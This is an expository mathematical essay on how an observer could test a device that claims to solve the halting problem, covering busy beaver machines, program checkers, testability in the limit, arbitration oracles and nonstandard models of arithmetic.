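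The machine looks extremely unlikely to halt. It halts only if a score that rises by 2 for every even number and falls by 1 for every odd one ever reaches −1. If each number were equally likely to be odd or even, independently of the others, the probability *r* that the score ever falls below its present value would satisfy *r* = 1/2 + *r*<sup>3</sup>/2, because the next number is either odd, which lowers the score immediately, or even, which raises it by 2 so that it then has to fall by 3. The solution below 1 is *r* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In the computation so far, the score has risen so high that it would have to fall by 1,073,720,885 points for the machine to halt, so Blanchard and colleagues put the chance of halting at about 4.84 × 10<sup>−224,394,395</sup>.

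But the sequence follows a fixed rule, not chance, and nobody has proved that its odd and even numbers stay balanced enough. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously hard. If the device answered "never halts" for Antihydra, the observer could ask it for a proof, but nobody knows whether one exists in ZFC.

For some machines, logicians know that the request would fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds one. Kurt Gödel proved that if ZF is consistent then so is ZFC, so the same machine tests both. Blanchard and colleagues also mention smaller machines found since, one with 636 states and an unverified one with 432. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mathstodon, gave 549 states as the apparent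 record for ZFC.

If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If ZFC is inconsistent, the machine halts, yet ZFC proves that it doesn't, because an inconsistent system proves everything. A search for a ZFC proof that the machine never halts therefore halts exactly when the machine does, so if a device gives different answers for the two, one answer is wrong. A proof from stronger axioms is possible, but the observer would have to trust those axioms.

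Other set theories allow smaller machines. In November theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a report that a contributor had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, an alternative to ZFC, is inconsistent. Every five-state machine has been proved either to halt or to run forever, so if ZFC is consistent, the smallest machine whose behavior can't be proved in ZFC has between six and several hundred states. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF can't determine the value of *S*(20).

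### Waiting as statistical evidence

Without a proof, an observer might still reason that a program that has run for a very long time will probably never halt. Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, try to make this precise. They choose an *N*-bit program at random, each equally likely, and draw a running time from a probability distribution that a computer can calculate. Given any *k*, a computer can then find a time *T* such that a program still running at *T* has a probability below 2<sup>−*k*</sup> of halting later. But this bound comes from the assumed distribution, which makes times beyond *T* improbable for every program.

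Calude and Stay support the assumption by pointing out that a program that halts at step *t* is also a short description of *t*, as "the step at which this program halts". Most large numbers have no short description, because there are too few short texts to describe them all. So if a program of *N* bits is still running after 2<sup>2*N*+2*c*+1</sup> steps, where *c* is a constant that depends on the computer, it can halt only at unusual times, which become rarer as the run goes on.

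A toy example in the paper has eight programs of three bits each. Two halt at step 1, four halt at steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two run forever. Of the six still running after step 5, four will halt. Of the four still running after step 14, two will halt, and of the two still running after step 16, none will. In a larger experiment, reported in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* (2002), Calude, Dinneen and Shu ran all programs of up to 84 bits on one universal machine and proved that every program still running after 100 instructions would never halt.

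The result depends heavily on the choice of computer. Calude and Stay note that one can design a universal machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, which makes the threshold absurdly low. For the 7,780-bit program on a more natural machine, the formula gives a threshold above 10<sup>4,684</sup> steps, which is more than any computer could run.

It also depends on the program being chosen at random. A programmer can write a short program that counts to 10↑↑10 and then halts. The six-state record machine is another exception. Fifty-six bits are enough to number all six-state machines, so the threshold would be near 10<sup>34</sup> steps if we ignore the constant. The record machine halts, but only after far more steps than that. Its halting time is one of the rare unusual ones because such a small machine describes it.

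An observer is likely to ask the device about programs that no other method has settled, and these are not a random sample either. Among the five-state machines, this kind of selection greatly changed the proportion that halt. After loop detection, about six million machines had neither halted nor been shown to loop, and only 183 of them, or about one in 33,000, eventually halt. The other deciders then removed nearly all the machines that run forever, leaving 220, of which 183 halt.

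## Testing the device with known answers and consistency checks

Checking answers one at a time does not show whether the device is right in general. Leitsch and colleagues propose testing it as a black box, judging it only by its answers and the time it takes. Human testers collect a finite set of programs, some that halt and some that never do, with a proof of the right answer for each. Then they ask the device about all of them.

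A single wrong answer refutes the claim that the device is always right. If the device uses randomness and its maker claims only that each answer is probably right, one error does not refute the claim, and the testers have to compare the device's error rate with the rate the maker promised.

### Choosing the test programs

Programs picked at random make a poor test. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* shows that, for Turing machines whose tape has one end, the share whose head runs off that end before halting approaches 100% as the number of states grows. Running off the end doesn't count as halting, so a device that always answered "never halts" would be right about almost all of these machines.

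The problem is milder for the five-state machines. The same box would give the right answer for 73% of the machines in the enumeration, and an ordinary program that only looks for loops settles about 97%. A good test set needs programs on which such simple methods fail. The thirteen machines that no decider settled qualify, but their answers are public, so the maker of a fake device could have stored them.

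Testers can write new programs whose answers only they know. They multiply two large random primes to get a number *N*, then write a program that tries every number from 2 up to some limit, halts if one of them divides *N*, and otherwise loops forever. The program halts exactly when the limit is at least as large as the smaller prime, which the testers know because they chose it. Anyone else would have to find a factor of *N* or run the program to learn the answer.

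### Timing the answers

Leitsch and colleagues also want the testers to compare the device's speed with the difficulty of the proofs. An ordinary program that settles halting questions by searching for proofs generally takes longer when the shortest proof is longer. The testers could ask about a program that plainly loops, then about Skelet #17, whose known proof is much longer, and then about the machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. If the device were always right and its speed did not depend on the proofs, Leitsch and colleagues would take this as a sign that it works differently from computable proof systems, but they would not call it a verification.

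A constant response time is at best weak evidence that the device works as claimed. Looking up a stored answer takes the same time however hard the proof was, and an ordinary program can delay its quick answers until a fixed time has passed. The testers also rarely know the length of the shortest proof.

Timing tests are also inconclusive when the claim is only about speed. Suppose the maker claims the device solves the satisfiability problem (whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true) in polynomial time. This claim covers formulas of every size. A device that took *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for formulas of up to 10,000 symbols and 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for longer ones would pass any test on short formulas. Leitsch and colleagues therefore want some information about the polynomial, such as its highest power. They also warn that tests on randomly generated formulas measure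 only the average speed.

### Hard to answer, easy to check

Testers don't need to know an answer in advance if they can easily check it afterwards. Leitsch and colleagues recommend problems that are easy to create and verify but hard to solve. Factoring is one such problem. If *N* is the product of two different random primes with 1,024 binary digits each, no publicly known method can recover the primes from *N* in a practical amount of time on today's computers.

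The device answers only halting questions, so the observer uses the divisor-searching program again, with a different limit *m* each time. The program halts exactly when the smaller prime is at most *m*. That prime lies between 2<sup>1023</sup> and 2<sup>1024</sup>, so the observer can find it with 1,023 questions, each halving the remaining range.

The same method works on a number small enough to follow by hand. Take 10,403, the product of two primes with seven binary digits each. The smaller prime lies between 64 and 127, and six questions find it:

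| Limit *m* | Device's answer | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | never halts | 96 to 127 |
| 111 | halts | 96 to 111 |
| 103 | halts | 96 to 103 |
| 99 | never halts | 100 to 103 |
| 101 | halts | 100 to 101 |
| 100 | never halts | 101 |

Dividing 10,403 by 101 gives 103, which confirms the result. A wrong answer at any point would have led to a number other than the smaller prime, and the division would have revealed the mistake.

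Many other problems fit this pattern. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) considers programs that may choose between several instructions at a step, and asks whether some series of choices makes such a program halt within a given number of steps. The evidence to check for a yes answer is the halting run. This question is NP-complete, which means that every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check can be translated into it.

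A device that factored *N* quickly would have enormous computing power, but this would not prove that it can solve problems a Turing machine can't. An ordinary program could answer each of the 1,023 questions by trying every number up to *m*. A large quantum computer could also factor *N* quickly, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994, and a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly.

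### Comparing answers with each other

Even without a proof or a quick check, the observer can look for contradictions between the device's answers. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, but it doesn't show which one.

The observer can give the device several copies of one machine, each rewritten in a way that doesn't affect whether it halts, such as by renaming its states, adding instructions that it never reaches, or making it count to a million before it starts. The device should give the same answer for every copy. A device that tossed a coin for each copy would give the same answer for all twenty of them with probability 2<sup>−19</sup>, or about one in 500,000. This test can't detect a device that always answers "never halts", because its answers are always consistent.

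A pair of programs of which exactly one halts will catch a device that always gives the same answer. The observer can build such a pair from any calculation that is certain to end in yes or no, such as whether the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π is even. One program does the calculation, then halts on yes and loops forever on no. The other does the reverse. The observer doesn't need to know the digit to know that the device should answer "halts" for exactly one of the two programs.

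If one program halts exactly when another doesn't, an ordinary computer can find out which one halts by running both until one stops. No general method can give every program such a partner, because that method would solve the halting problem. Checking the device's answers on these pairs therefore covers only questions that an ordinary computer could answer with enough time.

The observer can check whether the device's answers are consistent by combining two programs, *p* and *q*, into new ones. This works for any *p* and *q*, even if nobody can determine whether they halt. The observer writes a program Both, which runs *p* and then *q*, and a program Either, which alternates between them and halts as soon as one of them does. The device's answers for *p* and *q* determine what it should answer for Both and Either, so only 4 of the 16 possible combinations of the four answers are consistent.

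The observer can also split a program *p* into two versions, one that halts exactly when *p* halts after an even number of steps and one that halts exactly when *p* halts after an odd number. Exactly one version halts if *p* halts, and neither does if *p* runs forever.

Asking the same question twice can reveal that a device's answers vary by chance. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the two answers will differ about 2% of the time, so 300 such pairs will almost certainly include a contradiction.

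Asking the same question again does not help if the device stores its answers, because it will then repeat its mistakes. It could also use the stored answers to keep later ones consistent with them. The theory of program testing usually excludes such behavior. For example, Mori and Itoh assume in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* that a program's answer depends only on the current input. An observer who knows nothing about the inside of the device can't be sure that this assumption holds.

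### Counting how many programs halt

Leitsch and colleagues also suggest asking the device to compare the solutions of several problems, which may not require solving each one separately. For example, the observer could ask how many programs in a group halt. The University of Maryland's *HW 10 CMSC 452*, a set of exercises with solutions, explains how to turn this into halting questions. To ask whether at least *i* of the programs halt, the observer writes a program that runs them all in parallel and halts once *i* of them have halted.

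Gasarch, in *Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries*, shows that three questions of this kind are enough for seven programs. He credits the method to Beigel, Hay and Owings, who discovered it independently in the early 1980s. To see how it works, suppose that each of these programs searches the positive whole numbers:

| Program | Halts when it finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | a perfect number above 1,000 | halts at 8,128 |
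| B | an odd number, neither 1 nor prime, that is not a prime plus twice a square | halts at 5,777 |
| C | a fifth power that is the sum of four fifth powers | halts at 144<sup>5</sup> |
| D | a cube that is the sum of two cubes | never halts |
| E | a square that is twice another square | never halts |
| F | a power of 2 that is also a power of 3 | never halts |
| G | a prime that is one less than a multiple of 4 and the sum of two squares | never halts |

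The observer doesn't know the last column and asks:

1. **Do at least four halt?** The device answers no. (After a yes, the next question would be whether at least six halt.)
2. **Do at least two halt?** Yes.
3. **Do at least three halt?** Yes.

So if the device is right, exactly three of the seven programs halt. The observer runs them all in parallel until three have stopped. These are A, B and C, so D, E, F and G never halt, provided the device's count is correct. The observer reaches this conclusion without proving anything about cubes, squares or primes.

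In general, *n* questions are enough for 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 programs, so ten are enough for 1,000. The observer has to ask them one at a time, because each question depends on the previous answer. Gasarch proves that no method can settle every group of 1,000 programs with 999 halting questions fixed in advance.

Now suppose the device wrongly answers no to the third question, which makes the count two. The observer runs the programs, and two of them halt. If the observer ended the run here, they would wrongly conclude that the other five never halt. But if they keep those five running, another one halts after finitely many steps, which proves that the count was too low. This method detects every count that is too low, although the observer can't know in advance how long it will take. If the count is correct, no other program halts, and the observer never learns that it is safe to end the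 run.

This method never exposes a count that is too high. Suppose the device wrongly answers that at least four programs halt, then answers no when asked about six and about five, which makes the count four. A, B and C stop, and the observer waits for one more. D, E, F and G run forever, so the wait never ends, and the observer cannot rule out by watching that one of them is about to stop.

Cleverer questions can't remove this risk. Gasarch proves that for *n* programs, any method that asks fewer than *n* questions and is correct when the answers are right may run forever when they are wrong. For seven programs and three questions, the argument goes like this:

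1. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns. If the method finished for all of them, an ordinary computer could try all eight and list the results.
2. Seven programs can halt or not in 128 different combinations, so at least 120 combinations are missing from the list.
3. Write seven programs that each compute this list for the seven of them, pick the first missing combination, and halt or loop as it prescribes.
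4. The true combination for these programs is then not on the list, so the method gets them wrong even when a halting oracle answers the questions.

The observer can test a false count further by asking about each program separately. If the count is four, the device has to answer "halts" for one of D, E, F and G, or contradict itself. Asking for the step at which that program halts then exposes the error, unless the device answers no to every bound on the number of steps, in which case the observer can never refute the false "halts" or the false count.

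### Program checkers

Computer scientists have a general theory of testing a program by comparing its answers. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced it in the 1980s and published the journal version, *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, in 1995. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct on all inputs, so they set out to check one answer at a time. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois introduce the idea with a vendor who sells a mysterious new computer and promises it always works. The buyer only needs it to be right on the inputs they care about.

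A program checker is a fast program that uses random coin flips. It receives an input *x* and can call the program under test, *P*, on *x* and on other inputs. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's original definition, in which the user chooses a number *k* to set the level of confidence:

- If *P* is right on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.
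- If *P* is wrong on *x*, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>.

If *P* is right on *x* but wrong on some other input, the definition allows the checker to give either output. The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* stresses that a pass is evidence only for the answer on *x*, not for the whole program.

Kompella and Adleman built a checker for programs that compute the remainder of *a*<sup>*b*</sup> after division by *m*, a calculation used in RSA encryption. The checker uses the rule *a*<sup>*b*</sup> · *a*<sup>*f*</sup> = *a*<sup>*b*+*f*</sup>. Suppose *P* gives 4 as the remainder of 3<sup>5</sup> after division by 7. The checker picks a random *f*, say 2, and calls *P* for 3<sup>2</sup> and 3<sup>7</sup>. *P* correctly returns 2 and 3. But 4 · 2 = 8 leaves remainder 1, not 3, so *P* has made a mistake. The right answer for 3<sup>5</sup> is 5, and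 5 · 2 = 10 leaves remainder 3. Before this comparison, the checker tests whether *P* is right for most exponents, because otherwise two mistakes could cancel out.

Other problems that have checkers include graph isomorphism (whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points), and Leitsch and colleagues describe a related protocol for it. The halting problem has no checker. To show this, we have to let *P* be any device, not just a program. Otherwise a checker could output BUGGY every time, since no program answers every halting question correctly.

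Suppose a checker for halting existed, and set *k* = 2, so that both probabilities in the definition are at least 3/4. An ordinary computer could then decide whether any program *p* halts:

1. List every question that the checker could ask when its input is *p*. The list is finite because the checker's running time is limited.
2. Write out every possible table of answers to these questions in which the answer for *p* is "never halts".
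3. For each table, go through all the coin flips to calculate the probability that the checker outputs CORRECT.
4. If the probability is at least 3/4 for some table, answer "never halts". Otherwise answer "halts".

If *p* never halts, one of the tables contains a halting oracle's answers, and that table's probability is at least 3/4. If *p* halts, every table is wrong about *p*, so no table's probability is above 1/4. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

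Giving the checker unlimited time wouldn't help. A computer could search through ever larger finite tables until it found one for which the checker outputs CORRECT more than half the time. This search would confirm every true "never halts" answer in finite time, which is also impossible.

The time-limited question "does *p* halt within *t* steps?" has a checker whose running time depends on the number of digits in *t*, not on *t* itself. This follows from a theorem by Babai, Fortnow and Lund in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. A practical observer could use such a checker when running *p* for *t* steps would take far too long.

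### What each check catches

Some faulty devices could pass every consistency check, but each check catches certain errors:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | any wrong answer in the test set | errors on all other programs |
| Timing | a device that slows down when proofs are longer | stored answers and deliberate delays |
| Factoring | wrong answers during the search, or too little computing power | errors on questions without a time limit |
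| Rewritten copies | errors that depend on how a program is written | the same error on every copy |
| Pairs of which exactly one halts | the same answer for both programs | wrong answers for both programs |
| Programs built from others | answers that don't fit together | errors that fit together, such as "never halts" for everything |
| Repeated questions | errors that occur by chance | errors that the device repeats |
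| Counting | a count that is too low, if the observer keeps the programs running | a count that is too high |

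## What a tester can ever establish about the whole device

Each check in the last section misses some kind of error. Leitsch and colleagues suspect that it may be easier to refute a false hypercomputer with a single counterexample than to verify a true one. An observer could run all the checks side by side forever, but whether a counterexample must eventually turn up depends on what the device outputs.

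### Testing without end

The vocabulary for such endless tests comes from Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*. Fix a list of all programs and let the observer ask the device about them in order, so that the answers form an endless stream. After each answer an ordinary computer program, here called the test, considers everything received so far. It then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or withholds judgement. The hypothesis is that the device is a halting oracle, and a test can succeed in six ways:

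| | With certainty | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | The test withholds judgement at first and later accepts if and only if the hypothesis is true. | From some point on the test always accepts, if and only if the hypothesis is true. |
| Refute | The test withholds judgement at first and later rejects if and only if the hypothesis is false. | From some point on the test always rejects, if and only if the hypothesis is false. |
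| Decide | The test always reaches a final verdict, and the verdict is right. | The test may change its verdict finitely often, and it ends on the right one. |

The test has to succeed on every stream a device could produce. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because a program that printed "accept" forever would be right about any device that was a halting oracle.

Success in the limit is a weaker standard than success with certainty, because the observer never knows whether the verdict will change again. Any hypothesis that is refutable with certainty is also decidable in the limit, by a test that accepts it until a refutation appears and rejects it from then on.

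No test can verify with certainty that a device is a halting oracle. Kelly and Schulte credit the reason to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus: whenever the test accepts, the very next answer may be wrong. The other standards separate three claims that a maker might make for the device, none of which an ordinary computer could make true:

| Claim | Possible answers | Refutable with certainty | Decidable in the limit | Refutable in the limit |
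|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a halting oracle | "halts" or "never halts" | no | no | yes |
| It is a halting oracle that also gives the step | a complete number or "never halts" | yes | yes | yes |
| It is an arbitration oracle | 0 or 1 | yes | yes | yes |

### The plain halting oracle

Take a device that says only "halts" or "never halts". After the *n*th answer, the test does the following:

1. It runs the first *n* programs for *n* steps each.
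2. If a program that the device called "never halts" has halted, the test rejects, in this round and in every later one.
3. Otherwise it goes down the list of "halts" answers and counts how many it has confirmed before the first unconfirmed one. If the count is higher than in the round before, the test accepts. If not, it rejects.

If the device is a halting oracle, the runs eventually confirm every "halts", so the count keeps growing and the test accepts again and again. If the device gives a false "never halts", Step 2 detects it. If it gives a false "halts", the runs never confirm that answer, so the count stops there and the test rejects forever. The test therefore refutes the hypothesis in the limit.

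The test is little use at any given time, though. Suppose the third "halts" answer on the list is for the five-state busy beaver champion, and the first two programs halt quickly. The count can't pass the champion until round 47,176,870, so the test rejects a correct oracle tens of millions of times in a row before it accepts. No computable rule limits how long such a wait can last, because that rule would give every program a deadline for halting.

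No test can settle on "accept" for a true oracle and on "reject" for a false one, according to a theorem in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis* (Leshem, 2006). The theorem applies to any uncomputable stream of bits. The physicist David Deutsch had argued that experiments could never bear on such a stream, since a computer could print any finite list of measurements. Leshem shows that no such test exists even if the observer can keep measuring forever and change their mind any finite number of times.

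To see why, suppose that a test did decide the matter in the limit. On the correct stream its verdict would be "accept" from some round *m* on. An ordinary computer could then work out the correct stream for itself:

1. Write down all possible series of answers, one round longer each time, which gives 2, then 4, then 8 and so on.
2. Cross out a series, along with everything that continues it, as soon as the test rejects it at round *m* or later.
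3. To find the right answer about a program, wait until all the remaining series agree on it.

The computer never crosses out the correct series. The proof has to show that it crosses out every wrong one, with all its continuations, after a finite time. Suppose that some wrong beginning had surviving continuations of every length. It can continue only with "halts" or with "never halts", and at least one of these must again have surviving continuations of every length. Repeatedly choosing such a continuation produces an infinite wrong stream that the test accepts at every round from *m* on. This contradicts the assumption that the test ends up rejecting every wrong stream.

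So every wrong beginning dies out. Since there are only finitely many of any given length, step 3 always ends and the computer solves the halting problem. Nobody needs to know *m*, because a program with the right value written into it exists anyway. The step in this argument that produces the infinite stream is called König's lemma, and logicians call this style of reasoning a compactness argument.

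Leshem's proof has a gap at this step. Leshem considers every series that the test accepts in its last round, but should consider only those that it accepts in every round from *m* on. A test can accept infinitely many wrong series, such as 01, 001, 0001 and so on, and still eventually reject every wrong stream, because it accepts each of these streams only once. Kelly and Schulte had used the unbroken run of acceptances eleven years earlier, so the theorem still holds. Their version is also stronger, since it shows that the hypothesis isn't even verifiable in the limit.

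Leshem goes a little too far in concluding that a physicist who predicts an uncomputable stream has to give up either the prediction or the usual idea of falsifiability. Leshem calls a theory falsifiable only if some test decides it in the limit, and the counting test above does half of this, since it can refute a false theory.

A test can settle some uncomputable questions after finitely many errors. Suppose that the average of some noisy physical quantity is exactly a whole number *i*, and the observer wants to know whether program number *i* halts. After *n* measurements, the test rounds their average to the nearest whole number, runs the program with that number for *n* steps, and reports whether it has halted. With probability one, the rounded average eventually stays at *i*, and after that the verdict changes at most once, when the program halts. *Computability Limits of Sequential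 Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) extends this to fractions and shows that a computable test with finitely many errors exists for a set of possible averages if and only if a computer can decide in the limit which numbers belong to the set. The test in this example has to get only one halting question right, whereas a test of the device's stream faces infinitely many, and at no point has it finished correcting its mistakes about all of them.

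### Why the format of the answer matters

Suppose the device also gives the step at which each halting program halts, as a complete number. The researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out that this makes the hypothesis refutable with certainty. A tester can expose a false number by running the program for that many steps, and a false "never halts" by running the other programs for longer and longer, so any false answer is exposed after a finite time. Without the complete number, a false "halts" could escape refutation because the device could answer no to every bound on the number of steps.

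*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which proves a limit on automatic gatekeeping for AI agents, uses the same check in one of its proofs. The proof takes the record of a computation that used a halting oracle. It attaches to each "halts" answer the step at which the program halts, and it runs each program that got the answer "never halts" for longer and longer. If the record passes no matter how long these programs run, it contains no false answers.

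The compactness argument breaks down here because the next answer can now take infinitely many forms. Consider a program that never halts. The false answers "step 1", "step 2", "step 3" and so on all die out, but each later than the one before, so there is no round by which all of them have gone. The computer in the proof would wait forever for the remaining series to agree. Kelly and Schulte worked out how the number of possible answers limits what a test can achieve. For hypotheses that, like "this is a halting oracle", fix every answer in advance, their results come to this:

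| If the hypothesis is ... | Finitely many possible answers | Infinitely many possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| verifiable or decidable with certainty | impossible | impossible |
| refutable with certainty, or decidable or verifiable in the limit | a computer can derive every prediction | the predictions may be uncomputable |
| refutable in the limit | the predictions may be uncomputable | the predictions may be uncomputable |

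The first row assumes that at least two answers are possible, since otherwise there would be nothing to test. "May be uncomputable" is an understatement, because Kelly and Schulte construct a hypothesis that a computer can refute with certainty although no formula of arithmetic defines its predictions. Each predicted observation pairs a code for whether an arithmetical statement is true with a number that serves as evidence. Their test works without deriving predictions to compare with the data, and it often needs later observations to show that an earlier one was wrong.

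Taylor found something similar for devices that claim to do more than a halting oracle can. For example, a device might claim to decide whether a program halts on every possible input, which no machine with a halting oracle can do in general. If the device answers "no", it must name an input on which the program supposedly runs forever. The observer runs the program on that input and refutes the answer if the program halts. If the device answers "yes", it must also give, for any input the observer chooses, the step at which the program halts. If the "yes" is false, an observer who tries one input after another will eventually reach one on which the program runs forever, and will see that it doesn't halt at the step the device gave.

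All this depends on the number arriving complete. A real observer receives only finitely many bits in any finite time, so a long number has to come in pieces. In Kelly and Schulte's code, each binary digit is followed by a marker, which is 1 after the last digit of a number and 0 otherwise. Step 5, or 101 in binary, becomes 10 00 11. A device can send the marker 0 forever without finishing its number, and the observer never knows that the marker 1 isn't coming. In this code, the hypothesis fixes a single uncomputable stream of bits, so by the compactness argument it is no longer decidable in the limit, let alone refutable with certainty.

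### A weaker claim that bits can refute

Taylor's second result is about a claim that a tester can refute with certainty even when every answer is a single bit. An arbitration oracle is given only programs that output 0 or 1 if they halt. It correctly predicts the output of every such program that halts. For a program that never halts, it must still answer, but it may answer either 0 or 1.

To test a supposed arbitration oracle, the observer runs all the programs in rotation and rejects the claim as soon as one of them outputs something other than the oracle's prediction. If that never happens, the claim is true, because the definition only requires that no program's output contradict the prediction.

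No computer can be an arbitration oracle. Suppose a program O were one. Then we could write a second program, Opposite, that runs O on Opposite's own text and outputs the other bit. O always answers, so Opposite always halts, and O must therefore predict Opposite's output correctly. But Opposite outputs the bit that O did not predict, so O cannot exist.

This is the consistent guessing problem. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* (Aaronson, 2011) uses it to prove a stronger form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Suppose that some consistent list of axioms, which a computer could write out, proved or disproved every statement about programs. A computer could then guess a program's output by searching for a proof or disproof of the statement that the output is 1, and answering with whichever it found first. The search would always end, and because the axioms are consistent, the guess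 would be right whenever the program halts. But no computer can make such guesses for every program, so no such axioms exist. Aaronson later learned that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook has essentially the same argument.

A halting oracle can serve as an arbitration oracle. For each program *p* with output 0 or 1, the observer writes a version that halts only if *p* outputs 1, then asks the oracle whether that version halts. The observer reads "halts" as a prediction of 1 and "never halts" as a prediction of 0. This test will expose any ordinary computer presented as a halting oracle. The computer's predictions are computable, so at least one of them is wrong about a program that halts, and the observer sees the error after a finite time.

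In practice, the wait may be too long. If the fake's program is a million bits long, its Opposite is only slightly longer. The observer is sure to find an error by the time they have tested all programs of that length, but there are more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> of them.

Passing the test forever doesn't make a device a halting oracle. *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, a later post by Taylor, proves that no single program could solve the halting problem with the help of whatever arbitration oracle it happened to receive. Aaronson had asked about this in a comment on the 2011 post, and Andrew Drucker had replied with a sketch of a proof before noticing a gap in it. Taylor's argument runs roughly as follows:

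1. Suppose there were such a program. Then any program that consults a halting oracle could be rewritten to consult an arbitration oracle instead.
2. If a rewritten program halts with every possible arbitration oracle, an ordinary computer can confirm this in finite time. By compactness, finitely many answers from the oracle are enough to make it halt in every case.
3. A computer could therefore confirm that a program with a halting oracle halts, whenever it does. A halting oracle could then decide in every case whether it does.
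4. This is impossible, because Turing's contradiction also applies to machines with a halting oracle. They cannot decide the halting problem for machines of their own kind.

The compactness theorem does not apply to the arbitration oracle because many streams fit the oracle's definition. In the theorem's proof, a computer crosses out wrong streams until only the correct one is left. With the arbitration oracle, the remaining streams keep differing on programs that never halt, so the computer has no single answer to read off.

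### A device with extra numbers

Taylor also argued that yes/no answers can't refute any stronger claim than this one, because someone with an arbitration oracle could imitate a halting oracle. They would go through the statements about halting one by one and commit to each statement or its negation, always avoiding a contradiction with the axioms of arithmetic. This imitation can give false answers that no proof from the axioms would expose.

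Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning and rational agents, had raised this difficulty as an objection to Taylor's first result. The objection uses nonstandard models, structures that satisfy the usual axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. Call the axioms PA, for Peano arithmetic, and let Check be a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one. The construction then takes three steps:

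1. PA is consistent, so Check never halts. But PA can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.
2. Adding the false statement "Check halts" to PA therefore produces no contradiction. Aaronson calls theories of this kind "self-hating", because they imply their own inconsistency. Every consistent set of axioms has a model, so there is a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold and Check halts.
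3. In that structure Check halts at some step *h*. This can't be an ordinary number, because for each ordinary number PA proves that Check has not halted by then. So *h* is one of the extra numbers.

Now imagine a device that answers every halting question with whatever is true in this structure. About Check, the observer would learn the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does Check halt? | yes |
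| Does it halt within 10 steps? Within 10<sup>100</sup>? Within 10↑↑10? | no, for every bound the observer can write down |
| Does it halt after an even number of steps? After an odd number? | yes to exactly one of them |
| What is the last binary digit of the step? The one before it? | 0 or 1, however far the observer goes |
| Does the step have more than *k* digits? | yes, for every ordinary *k* |

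If the device prints the halting step, it prints digits without end. The observer can't treat this as evidence of fraud, because the step at which the six-state record machine halts also has more digits than anyone could read. The consistency checks of the last section can't expose the device either. PA proves the rules behind them, such as that a halting program stops after an even or an odd number of steps but not both, so the rules hold in the structure too.

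The device's only false answers are "halts" for programs that run forever. If a program really halts, it does so at an ordinary step *n*, and PA can prove this by going through the run. Whatever PA proves is true in every model, so the device says "halts". Every "never halts" from the device is therefore correct. The device is also right about any program that PA can prove runs forever, because what PA proves is true in the structure too.

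An observer who somehow knew that the device followed a model of PA could therefore rely on its "never halts" answers, which no amount of running can confirm, but not on its "halts" answers. If it said that the search for an odd perfect number never halts, there would be no odd perfect number. If it said that the search halts, the search might still run forever.

Such a device would still be a hypercomputer. Whenever a program halts with output 0 or 1, the structure contains the same run with the same output, so the device can serve as an arbitration oracle, which no computer can do. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* defines a class of oracles that matches the arbitration oracles and notes that they are as powerful as the complete, consistent extensions of PA. Some of these oracles are too weak to solve the halting problem.

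Kosoy's objection leaves the observer one substantial claim to test, which is that the device is a halting oracle in some model of PA. The observer tests it by adding the device's answers to PA as axioms and searching for a contradiction. If no model fits all the answers, finitely many of them already contradict PA, so the search will find a contradiction and refute the claim with certainty. But the test can't distinguish the ordinary numbers from a model of PA that has extra numbers.

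### Stronger axioms and simpler hypotheses

A tester could use a stronger theory than PA. Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, calls it reasonable to add the axiom that a system is consistent if we already rely on that system. PA with the axiom that PA is consistent proves that Check never halts, which exposes the device described above. ZFC proves this without an added axiom.

But the stronger system has models with extra numbers too. The same construction, applied to a program that searches for a contradiction in the stronger system, gives a new device that passes every check based on that system. Each added axiom rules out some impostors, but no list of axioms that a computer can write out rules out all of them. Turing showed in his doctoral thesis that one can prove any true statement of the form "this program never halts" by repeatedly adding consistency axioms, past the first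 infinite stage. But there are many ways to describe the infinite sequence of axioms to a computer, and picking one that proves the statement takes as much knowledge as settling the statement directly.

An observer can also add a false axiom. "Check halts" is consistent with PA, so an observer could adopt it and then reject a true halting oracle for answering "never halts". Consistency guarantees that a proof that a program never halts is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the same for a proof that a program halts. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) mentions an argument that this could happen even with ZFC, because the theory might prove that a machine halts when it does so only after a nonstandard number of steps.

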